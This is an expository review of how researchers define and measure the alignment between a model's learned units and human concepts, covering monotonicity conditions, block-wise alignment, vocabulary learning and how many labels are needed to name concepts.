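
Marconato and colleagues justify both conditions with an imaginary game. A person has a set of knobs, each controlling one interpretable factor, and a display of the model's units. Turning a knob intervenes on its factor. The person already knows each knob's name and tries to work out which unit corresponds to it. If only one unit responds to the size knob, and the person can follow how it responds, they name that unit "size".

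The game is easy when the encoder only reorders and rescales the factors. In the earlier table, turning the size knob from 0.8 to 0.9 moved one unit from −1.6 to −1.8 and left the other at 50. The person can name the first unit "size" and note that it decreases as size increases. If the units instead encode the sum and difference of size and position, each knob moves both units, so the person can't name either one "size" or "position".

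The person can tell that the shuffled unit has something to do with size, because it is the only unit that responds to the size knob. But as they turn the knob from 1 to 6, the reading falls, rises, falls, rises and falls again, and they could never predict the next reading from the previous ones. The folded unit can even mislead them about which knob affects it. If they turn the size knob from 3 to 4, the reading stays at 1, and they may conclude that the unit doesn't respond to size.

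So D1 lets the person find the right unit, and D2 lets them read it. Someone with a complete list of sizes and readings could decode the shuffled unit, but they would have to try every size to make that list.

The game becomes harder when one factor influences another. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a metal object that changes colour as it heats up. Turning the temperature knob therefore also moves the unit for colour. A person who knows this about metal will expect that. They can confirm that the colour unit does not depend directly on temperature by holding the colour fixed while they change the temperature, the test D1 describes.

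One reviewer asked Marconato and colleagues how they could be sure that people would make the right associations. They replied that the procedure was "purely hypothetical" and that they did not expect anyone to carry it out in full. Alignment serves as a measurable substitute for the procedure. In practice, researchers usually feed the model examples that people have labelled and look for units that match the labels. The claim that people can follow a monotone unit is plausible, but the 2023 paper supports it by argument, without testing it on people.

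### Why monotone maps

Marconato and colleagues chose D2 because they wanted a condition that allowed curved maps as well as obvious cases such as rescaling, while still guaranteeing that a person could transfer the names. They told the reviewers that the effects are easy to anticipate if increasing the hue a person sees always increases the model's hue.

When a unit's reading is the cube of the size, a person can infer something about new sizes from a few readings. Sizes 0.7 and 0.9 give readings of 0.343 and 0.729, so a reading of 0.512 must come from a size between 0.7 and 0.9. The person can infer this without knowing that the function is a cube. A single turn of the knob also shows whether the reading rises or falls with size over the whole range. The same reasoning fails for the shuffled unit. Sizes 1 and 3 give readings of 4 and 6, but a reading of 5 comes from size 5, which is not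 between 1 and 3.

Monotonicity preserves order but not distance. Enlarging the shape from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the cube by 0.091, whereas going from 0.9 to 1 raises it by 0.271. A person who took equal changes in the reading for equal changes in size would be wrong. Marconato and colleagues say that an application can impose a stricter version of D2. For example, a user who needs to compare differences in size could require a straight-line relationship between size and the reading. In *GlanceNets* they had said that an application could also relax the condition, so they never presented monotonicity as the only choice.

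### Why several units may copy one factor

Alignment does not require each factor to have only one unit, a property researchers call completeness. The 2022 definition assigns a different unit to each factor, although the 2022 paper adds that extra copies of a factor would do no harm. The 2023 definition explicitly allows such copies because it assigns a factor to each unit instead, and several units may be assigned the same factor.

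In the example of the heated metal, Marconato and colleagues imagine one unit that gives the temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit. Turning the knob from 20 °C to 30 °C moves the first reading from 20 to 30 and the second from 68 to 86. The person can call both units "temperature" because both respond only to that knob. Each unit is also monotone on its own, so any one of them is enough, which weakens the objection by Mahon and colleagues that people would have to search through sets of units.

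Over a full turn, the cosine of an angle falls from 1 to −1 and then climbs back, so most of its values correspond to two angles, and the same is true of the sine. If one unit encodes the cosine and another encodes the sine, both satisfy D1 and fail D2, even though together they determine the angle. To cover cases like this, Marconato and colleagues define a block-wise version of alignment, which treats a group of units as a whole.

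### Two related definitions

*The Standard Interpretable Model*, by Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), builds a similar condition into a general theory of interpretability. They argue that what a person means by "size" shows in how their score changes when an apple changes, because a score of 1.3 for one apple means nothing by itself. If a transformation always raises the person's score, it must also raise the model's. The two scores can rise by different amounts, because even people measure size in different units. When nobody can transform the objects directly, any two objects in a data set can be treated as one object before and after a change.

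This condition is stricter than D2 about direction. A unit equal to −2 times the size satisfies D2, but it falls when the apple grows, so it fails the condition of Barbiero and colleagues unless someone flips its sign. Their condition also excludes much of the mixing that D1 forbids. Suppose a unit equals the sum of size and position, and a shape grows from 0.8 to 0.9 while moving left from 0.5 to 0.3. The unit falls from 1.3 to 1.2, although a person would say that the shape got larger.

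*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025), which shares authors with the paper that proposed the 2023 definition, does not require monotonicity. It studies models whose concepts take discrete values, such as the digits in a pair of handwritten numbers. Under its definition, such a model has the "intended semantics" if its concepts match the true ones up to reordering and an invertible map for each concept, and if the layer that predicts the label undoes those changes. The shuffled size unit would meet the requirement on concepts.

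They assume that the learned concepts are initially unnamed and that users match them to labelled data afterwards. For separate concepts, a standard matching algorithm can recover the correspondence exactly. This approach suits concepts whose values have no natural order. The shapes in dSprites are a square, an ellipse and a heart, and a unit that numbers them 3, 1, 2 is no harder to read than one that numbers them 1, 2, 3. D2 has a clear meaning only for factors whose values have an order, such as size. The two definitions give opposite results for the shuffled sizes, and the difference depends on whether the user has a labelled example of every size.

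### Where the conditions have to hold

Marconato and colleagues do not consider perfect alignment sufficient or strictly necessary for successful communication. People may still misunderstand an explanation because they are inattentive or have too much information to take in. But people often communicate well with words they understand slightly differently, so approximate alignment may be enough. How much misalignment is tolerable depends on the application.

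Alignment also needs to hold only for the concepts and values that appear in the messages. If a model sorts apples into ripe and unripe, its colour unit must be aligned for red but need not be for blue. Similarly, the folded unit gives readings of 3, 2 and 1 for the three smallest sizes, so it satisfies both conditions in an application where larger shapes never occur. If a shape of size 6 appeared, its reading would be 3, and the user would mistake it for the smallest size.

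## Whether human concepts should replace the world's factors as the reference

In the examples so far, the factors were size and horizontal position, which people already understand. Few factors behind real observations are that familiar, and in 2023 Marconato and colleagues stopped assuming that they are and added a person as a second observer. The model and the person receive the same observation X. The model turns it into the units M, and the person turns it into human concepts H, the variables that this person uses and names when describing what they see.

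Some generative factors, such as the wavelengths of light reaching a camera, vary in ways that some people cannot see. A colour-blind person may see red and green apples as the same colour, so a unit that tracks redness exactly will change between two pictures that they describe identically. A model that merged the two colours would be easier for this person to read, but it could no longer be used to explain a decision that depended on redness.

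People also use concepts that are not among the factors. An apple looks ripe because of biological processes that most people know nothing about. Redness is part of that appearance, not a cause of it, but almost everyone understands redness because it is useful to notice. A model with one unit for each biological process could satisfy both D1 and D2 with respect to the factors, even though most shoppers would not understand what its units represent.

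The right vocabulary also depends on the reader. To make sense of a diagnosis, a doctor may need a model's explanation to include the word "intraepithelial", which means within the layer of cells that covers an organ. The same word may make the explanation unreadable for a patient.

Marconato and colleagues apply D1 and D2 unchanged to the map from H to M. For each value of a concept, this map gives the distribution of the units over all the observations that the person would describe that way. The name-transfer game is harder to define for human concepts. Turning a factor's knob changes the picture, but a human concept is a description of the picture, so nobody can turn it directly. An apple becomes redder when it ripens, when someone paints it or when a red lamp shines on it, and these changes may move different units. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that a user may not know how changing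 a concept would affect the observation, but they don't specify which changes should count.

### Red, green and blue units for a person who speaks of hue

Suppose a program colours shapes by setting the intensity of red, green and blue light, each from 0 to 1, and a model recovers the three intensities exactly. The representation is perfectly aligned with these factors, but the person looking at the shapes thinks in terms of hue, vividness and brightness. The table shows the values of the model's units as the hue moves around the colour circle while vividness and brightness stay fixed.

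| Colour the person sees | Hue | Red unit | Green unit | Blue unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 0° | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Yellow | 60° | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Green | 120° | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Cyan | 180° | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Blue | 240° | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Magenta | 300° | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Only the green unit changes between red and yellow, so a person who tried only those colours would reasonably name it "hue". But the green unit stays at 0.8 from yellow to cyan and then falls from cyan to blue. While it stays at 0.8, the red unit changes first, and then the blue unit. Even from red to blue, where the hues have a clear order, no unit keeps rising or keeps falling, so D2 fails.

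D1 fails too. Halving the brightness of a yellow shape changes the units from (0.8, 0.8, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.4, 0.1), although the hue is still 60°. The green unit therefore depends on both hue and brightness.

The units still contain the hue. When the red intensity is the largest of the three and the green is at least as large as the blue, the hue in degrees is

60 × (green − blue)/(largest − smallest)

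For an orange shape with units (0.8, 0.5, 0.2), this gives 60 × 0.3/0.6 = 30°. Other cases need slightly different formulas. The block-wise version of alignment would let the three units jointly stand for the three concepts if the person can follow the combined map. Marconato and colleagues accept polar coordinates for an object's position as such a map, and they suggest user studies to learn which maps people can follow.

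A web designer who specifies colours by their red, green and blue intensities every day already has those intensities as concepts and would need no formula. The same three units are therefore aligned for the designer but not for someone who knows only hues.

### "True" factors as reference variables

The red, green and blue intensities counted as the true factors only because the program stored them. Another program could draw the same pictures from stored values of hue, vividness and brightness. The person's concepts would then be the true factors, and the model's red, green and blue units would count as entangled, even though neither the pictures nor the model had changed.

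Physical systems raise the same problem without any program to consult. In the resistor circuit that Joshi and colleagues use as an example, only two of the four factors can vary freely, because two laws connect temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V:

R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)) and V = IR

Here R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, and α is a constant of the material. If R₀ is 100 ohms at 20 °C and α is 0.004 per degree, the resistance at 45 °C is 110 ohms, and a current of 0.1 amperes gives a voltage of 11 volts. Temperature and current are enough to calculate the other two quantities, and so are voltage and current. Temperature and resistance are not enough, because each determines the other and neither gives the current.

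Whether a unit counts as disentangled then depends on which pair of factors a researcher chooses. If the factors are temperature and current, a unit that tracks voltage mixes them. At 0.1 amperes, heating the resistor from 45 °C to 70 °C raises the voltage from 11 to 12 volts, and changing the current at a fixed temperature also changes the voltage. If the factors are voltage and current, the same unit is disentangled, and a unit that tracks temperature mixes them. Raising the current from 0.1 to 0.11 amperes while keeping the voltage at 11 volts requires a resistance of 100 ohms, so the resistor must cool from 45 °C to 20 °C.

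Joshi and colleagues conclude that the right level of description depends on the task and can't be determined from the representation. A learner that hasn't been given Ohm's law, V = IR, is not wrong to give voltage its own unit, even though current and resistance already determine it. Common disentanglement scores handle this redundancy badly.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) take a more radical view in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability research. They treat "ground-truth" factors as formal reference variables that a researcher chooses in order to state which distinctions the available evidence can recover. On this view, a recovery theorem establishes what structure the evidence fixes, but not which entities exist. They compare choosing factors to choosing between Cartesian and polar coordinates, which describe the same geometry.

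Which differences an investigator can detect depends on what they can observe and do. In an example from Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, one of two iron filings is magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, but a magnet does. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in a set of texts, no method can separate them using those texts alone. The researchers therefore judge a representation by whether it preserves the distinctions that the available observations and interventions can reveal, and they consider two representations that preserve the same distinctions equally good.

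This undermines the claim that G is the natural standard, but it doesn't establish that H should replace it. Temperature with current and voltage with current preserve the same structure, yet someone who knows only volts can read the voltage pair more easily. Equivalent representations are therefore not always equally readable, and readability is the reason for bringing in a person at all. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues also warn that favouring whatever people find interpretable risks a streetlight effect, in which researchers overlook structure that affects a model's behaviour but fits no human concept.

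### Recovering only the chosen concepts

If no list of factors is privileged, researchers can start from the concepts that someone cares about and ignore the rest. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) do this in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*. They assume only that the data has some hidden representation Z in which each chosen concept is a direction, not that Z is the true mechanism behind the data. An image's redness, for example, is a weighted sum of the coordinates of Z, and all images with the same redness lie on one flat slice of the space.

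The learner needs a base collection of data and several filtered collections. To make a filtered collection, someone picks a concept and a level, such as fairly red, and keeps the images that seem close to that level. The theorem holds even if these judgments are imprecise, provided the errors are normally distributed with the same spread everywhere on the scale. For redness and size, the base collection plus three filtered ones would be enough: fairly red objects, fairly large objects, and objects that are both very red and very large. The learner doesn't need labels showing which concepts were used to filter each collection.

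n concepts typically need n + 2 collections, however many dimensions Z has. Rajendran and colleagues compare this with methods that reconstruct the whole generating process. If Z has 1,000 dimensions and someone wants 5 concepts, those methods need about 1,000 collections, while theirs needs 7.

The theorem recovers each concept up to order, scale and a constant shift. A recovered unit therefore has a straight-line relationship with its concept, which is more than D2 requires. This stronger result comes from the assumption about the filter. If a person's judgments of redness are less precise for very red objects than for pale ones, the assumption fails for that person's scale of redness.

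In simulations with two to four concepts and three to eight hidden dimensions, a linear prediction from the learned units explained 94% to 99% of the variance in the true concept values. The simulated filters followed the assumed form exactly, so the simulations test the mathematics, not whether people filter images that way. Rajendran and colleagues also applied the idea to truthfulness in LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter language model, assuming that the model already represented truthfulness as a direction. Shifting the model's activations raised its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for the best earlier technique they tried.

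Because a person does the filtering, this approach brings H into the training data. If a doctor sorts the scans, the recovered concept is the doctor's. The approach doesn't help with concepts the person doesn't have, and it cannot show that a model relies on something nobody thought to filter for.

### Translating between two vocabularies

In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) let the model keep its own variables and ask whether a translation connects them with the person's. Their example is a classifier of coloured digits with two unnamed inputs and an unnamed output. The proposed translation is "one" and "red" for the inputs and "even" for the output. For a zero that isn't red, the inputs are (0, 0) and the classifier outputs 1.

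There are two ways to reach a conclusion about this digit:

- Run the classifier, then translate its output of 1 into "even".
- Translate the inputs into "not one, not red", then let the person reason that the digit is a zero and therefore even.

Barbiero and colleagues call the classifier interpretable to that person through that translation if both routes lead to the same answer for every input, and partially interpretable if they agree only for some inputs.

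The red, green and blue units can satisfy this definition. Suppose a fruit sorter uses the three intensities to label fruit as ripe, and a person judges ripeness by hue. The formula for hue is the translation, and the sorter satisfies the definition if its labels always agree with the person's judgments. But the definition does not limit how complicated a translation can be. Barbiero and colleagues accept that any function is interpretable in principle, though they note that not every user will find it easy to understand. A person who has neither the formula nor software that applies it cannot use the translation.

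Agreement is also hard to check, because there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible images of 10 by 10 black or white pixels, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If ten yes-or-no concepts contain all the information needed for the prediction, it is enough to check their 1,024 combinations. This doesn't work if the concepts leave out relevant information.

The two routes can also agree on the answer when the labels are wrong. Barbiero and colleagues imagine a model with Latin labels in which "unum", the word for one, is active for zeros, and "nulla", their label for zero, is active for ones. If the translation turns "unum" into "zero" and "nulla" into "one", both routes still give the right answer about whether the digit is even. But a reader of Latin who took the labels at face value would misread every digit. Noticing and correcting the swap requires additional information, such as labelled examples of zeros and ones.

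### Teaching people new words

A translation needs a counterpart in the person's vocabulary. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that machines have concepts for which people lack words, and that people should coin and learn new ones. They expect even machine concepts that look familiar to differ from human ones. For example, OpenAI researchers found a "sentiment neuron" that correlated fairly well with the sentiment of a text. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept sentiment_M, to remind researchers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways not yet discovered.

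A simple method, tested on Google's language model Gemma, adds a word to the model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents this word. The model therefore behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent. The training data are prompts that contain the new word, each with a preferred and a rejected response.

Two of the words conveyed human concepts to the model. One meant keeping to a requested length. In a test that asked for answers of several hundred words, the original model never met the length limits, but with the new word it met them much more often. The other word meant variety. When Gemma had to guess a randomly chosen number from 1 to 9, it favoured 5 and 7 so strongly that it would find the number only about 20% of the time even with 100 guesses, whereas random guessing would find it 69% of the time within 10. The new word made Gemma's guesses much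 more varied.

A third word, good_M, was meant to convey the model's concept to people, rather than a human concept to the model. Hewitt and colleagues trained it on the responses that Gemma had rated highest and lowest. When they asked for "extremely good_M" responses, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not good_M" ones. When asked for a good_M recipe, Gemma wrote an effusive one, and when asked for the opposite, it refused to give the recipe. These results are stronger evidence that people can use good_M to control the model than that they understand the word, because a person can put it in a prompt and observe the output but still has to work out which qualities Gemma rates highly.

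The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, which mastered chess by playing against itself. They showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions. According to Hewitt and colleagues, each of the four had won a world championship title. They say that a new concept must lie just beyond what the learner already understands, so a beginner might learn nothing from the same positions.

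One objection is that existing words are enough, because people can use them to describe any concept at length. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but consider such descriptions too cumbersome. A word like "house" is useful partly because people can build "houseboat" and "courthouse" from it. Another objection is that machine concepts will converge on human ones as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that superhuman systems are likely to widen the gap, since they do things people don't yet know how to do.

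Learning new words changes H but not the model. Someone who learns to think in red, green and blue intensities can read the three colour units without retraining the model. It is reasonable to ask users to learn three intensities, but learning thousands of unfamiliar units would take far more study than most users could manage.

### Aligned variables with different causal relations

People know what each of their concepts means and how those concepts affect one another. Marconato and colleagues return to the metal object that changes colour when it heats up. Suppose the person's concepts are its temperature H₁ and its colour H₂, and the model has aligned units M₁ and M₂. The person understands that temperature affects colour, but in the model's causal structure neither unit affects the other.

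Nobody would notice the difference by looking at pictures. A grey bar at 20 °C produces the units for 20 °C and grey, and a glowing bar at 800 °C produces the units for 800 °C and red. The difference appears when someone asks what would happen if the grey bar were heated to 800 °C:

- The person changes the temperature in their own mental model, concludes that the bar would glow red, and translates both values into units. The result is 800 °C and red.
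- The person sets M₁ to 800 °C and lets the model work out the consequences. Since M₁ doesn't affect M₂, the result is 800 °C and grey.

If the model used only its colour unit to classify bars as safe or unsafe to touch, it would now classify a bar at 800 °C as safe. The user would get this dangerous answer despite having read both units correctly.

Marconato and colleagues call the model an aligned causal abstraction of the person's concepts if the two routes always lead to the same distribution over the units. This requires aligned units and matching effects of interventions, and neither guarantees the other. Earlier work on causal abstraction required matching effects but did not require that a person could follow the map between the variables.

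The hot bar gives a further reason why alignment isn't sufficient for communication. Another is that an explanation can be aligned with a person's concepts without being faithful to the network it explains. For example, some methods extract concepts from a network after training, and those concepts may match a doctor's vocabulary perfectly without reflecting how the network reached its diagnosis.

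Marconato and colleagues call alignment a necessary condition for transferring names when they discuss causal abstraction. They also hold that perfect alignment is not strictly necessary. These claims are compatible if the condition allows alignment that is approximate or limited to the concepts in use.

### Whether a personal standard can be general and affordable

If readability depends on the person, a result for one user may not hold for the next, and every user may have to label data. The first worry is partly mistaken, because the conditions for readability are the same for everyone and only the concepts that go into them vary. Similarly, a legibility test can be general even though people read different languages. Vocabularies also overlap, since most sighted people share words for common colours and doctors in one specialty share technical terms. Researchers could therefore often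 test a representation against a group's vocabulary, although such a test would still not cover members whose concepts differ from the group's, such as a colour-blind person.

The cost is a more serious problem, and Marconato and colleagues don't claim to have solved it. Crowd workers can label hair colour cheaply but lack the expertise to label medical scans. Labels gathered from online sources or language models may omit a concept that matters or blend several people's meanings of one word. Even if such a label has a familiar name, the user may mean something different by it.

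They suggest training on generic labels first and then adjusting the model with a few labels from the user. This saves effort only if the generic labels contain most of the information needed to recover the user's concepts. The user could also label only the least aligned concepts, but identifying those requires an estimate of alignment before the labels are available, and how to obtain one is an open question. Their own GlanceNets were the only concept-based models they knew of in 2023 that explicitly aimed for alignment. GlanceNets aimed for alignment with the generative factors, however, and would also need a way of collecting the user's labels.

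Recovering the world's factors can reduce the number of labels needed to learn human concepts, even if those factors are the wrong final standard. Once a model has separate units for red, green and blue intensity, a published formula converts them into hue for everyone who uses that concept, with no new labels. No such formula exists for what a particular grocer means by "ripe", so the grocer would have to supply examples.

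## Which maps preserve meaning and how many labels naming needs

The number of examples the grocer must supply depends on which maps could connect "ripe" with the model's units. If any map were possible, the grocer would need a long list of labelled fruit to identify the right one. If the map had to rise steadily, a few might be enough. Marconato and colleagues added D2, which requires maps to be monotone, to ensure the second case. But for many factors, the stricter definition of disentanglement already ensures it.

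### Why a continuous invertible map is monotone

Suppose shapes can have any size between 0.5 and 1, and a unit's reading is a deterministic, continuous and invertible function of size. Any pair of different sizes can be moved to any other by changing both sizes at steady rates, with the smaller size going to the smaller and the larger to the larger. For example, (0.5, 0.6) becomes (0.8, 1) when the smaller size moves from 0.5 to 0.8 while the larger moves from 0.6 to 1.

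As the two sizes change gradually from 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.8 and 1, the smaller stays below the larger. Different sizes always give different readings, so the difference between the two readings is never zero. Since that difference changes continuously, it cannot change sign without passing through zero. So if enlarging the shape from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the reading, enlarging it from 0.8 to 1 must raise it too. The same holds for any other two pairs, so the reading either always rises with size or always falls.

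For factors like this, the stricter definition implies D2. Joshi and colleagues treat the two as the same when they describe recovery under smooth invertible maps as recovery "up to a smooth monotonic nonlinear function". Their example for the electrical circuit is an encoder that outputs (tanh T, R³, ∛I, sinh V), all increasing functions. Continuity is a realistic assumption because the outputs of a standard neural network change continuously with the pixels, so the unit changes gradually with size wherever the picture does.

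This weakens one argument for alignment. Marconato and colleagues warned that a disentangled unit could be "an arbitrary shuffling of the continuous line". Such a unit would satisfy D1, but an ordinary network could not compute it from gradually changing pictures. The proof needs a deterministic encoder, because a noisy one can distinguish sizes by the spread of its readings alone.

### Where the gap survives

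If an invertible map doesn't have to be continuous, it can cut a factor's range into pieces and rearrange them. For example, a unit could encode a factor between 0 and 1 by adding 0.5 to every value below 0.5 and subtracting 0.5 from the rest. Each value gets a different output, but 0.49 maps to 0.99 and 0.5 maps to 0. A network can approximate this jump only with a steep drop, which repeats outputs that belong to other values. The approximation is therefore not invertible, although it may give only a narrow band of values around 0.5 the same outputs as other values.

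The proof also fails when a factor's values fall into separate ranges. Suppose the grocer sells only cherries, 2 to 3 cm across, and melons, 15 to 25 cm across. A unit could equal the diameter for cherries and 40 minus the diameter for melons. This unit is continuous at every size that occurs and gives each size a different value, but it rises with size among the cherries and falls among the melons. Sliding a pair of cherry sizes to a pair of melon sizes, as the proof requires, would pass through sizes the grocer doesn't sell. The six sizes in dSprites are an extreme case, with six ranges of one value each, so a unit can shuffle them.

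Categories often have no order to preserve. A unit with ten levels can represent the ten handwritten digits in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, all of them invertible. D2 would accept only two of these, counting order and its reverse, but nothing in the shapes of the digits would lead a model to number them that way. To name all ten levels, a person needs a labelled example for at least nine of them and can work out the tenth by elimination.

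Hue has a different problem. It is circular, so no single continuous unit can encode it invertibly. Turning a hue and its opposite by 180° swaps them, which reverses the sign of the difference between their readings. If red reads 0.3 higher than cyan, for example, the difference goes from 0.3 to −0.3. Because it changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere during the turn, so some pair of opposite hues shares a reading. Recording hue in degrees gives each hue its own reading but introduces a jump. Hues of 359° and 1° are almost the same red, but their readings differ by 358.

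### Monotone units that are hard to read

Raising a factor between 0 and 1 to the ninth power gives a continuous, invertible and increasing map, so it satisfies D2. But 0.5⁹ is about 0.00195, so the lower half of the factor's range maps to readings below 0.002, while the top tenth maps to readings from 0.39 to 1. On a display with two decimal places, every value up to 0.55 would appear as 0.00. A little noise in the readings would also make values in the lower half hard to tell apart.

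D2 also accepts rising and reversed scales equally, but people learn rising ones more readily in function-learning experiments, where participants predict one quantity from another and then see the right answer. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, list several established findings. People learn rising straight lines more readily than falling ones, and faster than rising curves. They also learn monotone relations better than non-monotone ones, and find cyclic relations harder than non-cyclic ones. Little, Shiffrin and Laham (2024), in *Function estimation*, add that random pairings are difficult to learn, and a reader of a shuffled unit faces such pairings. These findings support the boundary that D2 draws, but they also show that people find some monotone maps much easier than others.

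*Memory, perceptual, and motor costs affect the strength of categorical encoding* cites estimates of how strong these expectations are. Before seeing any data, people treat a rising straight line as about ten times as likely as a falling one, and 100 to 1,000 times as likely as a nonlinear relation. Yet in the study's own experiment, participants learned the weights of a family of objects whose weight rose with size along a gentle S-shaped curve, and they grouped the objects as strongly as when the relation was a straight line. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people had failed to learn families whose weight rose and fell as size increased. The S-curve result fits D2 better than a rule that allows only straight lines.

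People disagree more about curves outside the range they have practised on. Little and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants learned part of a parabola. For new inputs, some participants continued the curve, while others gave answers close to the one they had learned for the nearest familiar input. Two people who learned to read the same curved unit on small shapes could therefore interpret its readings for large shapes differently.

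Jagadish and colleagues suggest that these preferences come from everyday experience. They had a language model generate about 10,000 realistic prediction problems, such as predicting weight from calories eaten. About 75% of the relations were straight lines, mostly rising. A network trained on these problems had the same difficulties as people, with an average error of 0.53 on rising lines and 0.93 on falling ones. If experience is the cause, practice should help people such as astronomers, who are used to a brightness scale on which larger numbers mean fainter stars.

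### Codes that people read although they fail the conditions

D1 and D2 also exclude some codes that people can read easily. An object 3 units to the right of a corner and 4 units above it is 5 units from the corner, at an angle of about 53°. Moving it to the right changes both the distance and the angle, so units that encode polar coordinates fail D1. A one-hot code uses a separate unit for each category, with (1, 0, 0) for a square, (0, 1, 0) for an ellipse and (0, 0, 1) for a heart. Each unit depends only on the shape, but it is 0 for two of the three shapes, so it fails D2 whatever order the shapes are put in.

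Block-wise alignment allows both codes. Marconato and colleagues divide the factors and the units into groups. Each group of units may depend on only one group of factors, but may mix the factors within it. The average map for each group must be invertible. It must also be simulatable, meaning that a person can anticipate how changing the factors will change the units. In the name-transfer game, the person then names whole groups instead of single units. The cosine and sine of a hue can form such a group, although neither is monotone.

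Simulatability depends on what the person knows and how much they can keep in mind, so nobody can check it from the formula alone. Marconato and colleagues expect people to be able to follow a representation that rotates and shifts the coordinate axes and then rescales each one. They suggest that a conformal map of an object's position, which preserves the angles at which lines cross, may be too hard.

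Two maps of the same mathematical type can differ in how easily people follow them. One conformal map turns (x, y) into (x² − y², 2xy). An object at (3, 4) then has unit values (−7, 24), and moving it to (4, 4) changes them to (0, 32). The map is invertible for positive coordinates, but few people could predict that change. Another conformal map is easier to follow because it gives the angle and the logarithm of the distance, which are polar coordinates with distance on a log scale.

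The factors in a group should also be "semantically compatible". A group that mixed the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky would make naming much harder, because changing the nose could affect the units a person associates with the sky. Marconato and colleagues at first called compatibility a psychological issue, but they reworded the passage to avoid that claim when a reviewer asked for a reference.

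Without a test of simulatability, block-wise alignment excludes very little. If all the factors are put into one group and all the units into another, any invertible mixture passes the grouping condition, and only people's inability to follow the mixture could rule it out. The definition then amounts to calling a representation readable if people can read it. Another reviewer recommended publication but still doubted that the mathematics captured human subjectivity.

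### How many labels each kind of map needs

To use a unit, a person has to know which factor it follows and which value each reading stands for. For the six sizes in dSprites, an arbitrary invertible map can match readings to sizes in 720 ways, and finding the right one takes labelled examples of at least five sizes. A monotone map leaves only two possibilities, because the readings must either rise or fall with size. One labelled picture is enough to tell which, since the six readings can be found from unlabelled pictures. For example, if a picture of size 2 gives the second-lowest reading, the readings rise with size, and if it gives the second-highest, they fall.

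A continuous factor has infinitely many values, so no finite number of labels could determine an arbitrary map. If the map is monotone, labels at values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 determine the value of every other reading to within a tenth of the scale. Labels at just the two ends determine only the direction and the range. With the ninth-power unit, a straight line between those two labels would give a reading of 0.39 a value of 0.39, when the true value is 0.9.

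Marconato and colleagues claim that alignment reduces the number of labels needed by far more. They consider a user with ℓ yes-or-no concepts that can change independently, and a representation that encodes the same information invertibly but without alignment. Matching the representation to the concepts might take up to 2^ℓ labelled examples. With an aligned representation, the number grows only in proportion to ℓ, because changing each concept once is enough to identify its unit.

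The exponential figure is correct in the worst case. There are 2^ℓ combinations of concepts, an arbitrary invertible map can give them codes in any order, and each labelled picture reveals the code of one combination. But the reduction from 2^ℓ to order ℓ doesn't require D2. The stricter definition of disentanglement is enough, because a unit that follows one yes-or-no concept and distinguishes its two values either rises or falls from "no" to "yes", so it is monotone.

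D2 saves labels only when factors have more than two ordered values. The table gives the number of labelled pictures needed for ten factors. In the first row, the user must see every combination. In the other rows, the user starts from one picture and changes one factor at a time, without working out any values by elimination. The last row assumes that the user has already learned the possible readings of each unit from unlabelled pictures.

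| What the user knows about the map | Two values per factor | Six values per factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invertible, may mix factors | 1,024 | 60,466,176 |
| Invertible, one factor per unit | 11 | 51 |
| Monotone, one factor per unit | 11 | 11 |

Changing several concepts at once can further reduce the number of pictures needed. For ten yes-or-no concepts, five well-chosen pictures are enough. Five pictures allow 16 different patterns of "yes" and "no" if a pattern and its reverse count as one. Each concept can therefore have its own pattern, and the unit that shows this pattern or its reverse matches that concept. The number of pictures needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of concepts.

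Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, prove a similar result for labelled pictures that nobody has specially chosen or altered. They assume that the units already match the user's concepts up to order and an element-wise map. Their method predicts each concept from a sum of curves, one per unit, with a penalty that pushes the contribution of irrelevant units to zero. It then pairs the concepts with different units so that the total contribution is as large as possible. The following number of labelled examples is sufficient:

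n ≥ 64c²σ²(p + √(8p log(d/δ)) + 8 log(d/δ)) / E²

Here d is the number of concepts, p is the number of coefficients that describe each curve, σ is the noise in the labels, E is the allowed error in the coefficients and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The constant c depends on how strongly the units correlate. If δ is 5% and p is 1, raising the number of concepts from 10 to 1,000 multiplies the bound by about 1.8. With 10 concepts, raising the number of coefficients per curve from 1 to 100 multiplies it by about 4.2.

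This bound depends on how many coefficients it takes to describe the curve from a reading back to the concept, not on whether the curve is monotone. A shuffled unit with six readings needs only five coefficients besides the average. The curve that undoes a ninth power is monotone, but it is so steep near zero that simple curves fit it badly. A disentangled representation with a simple map therefore needs few labels, even when a person would find the map hard to read.

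In experiments by Fokkema and colleagues, the method needed far fewer labels when the encoder's units followed the variables more closely. They tested two encoders on simulated data with ten variables, using a version of the method that fits straight lines. With the better-disentangled encoder, the method mismatched 3% of the variables with 10 labelled examples and almost none with 20. With the other encoder, it still mismatched 20% with 100 examples and 2% with 1,000. The theorem requires correlations between units to be below 1/14, but the method also worked with stronger ones.

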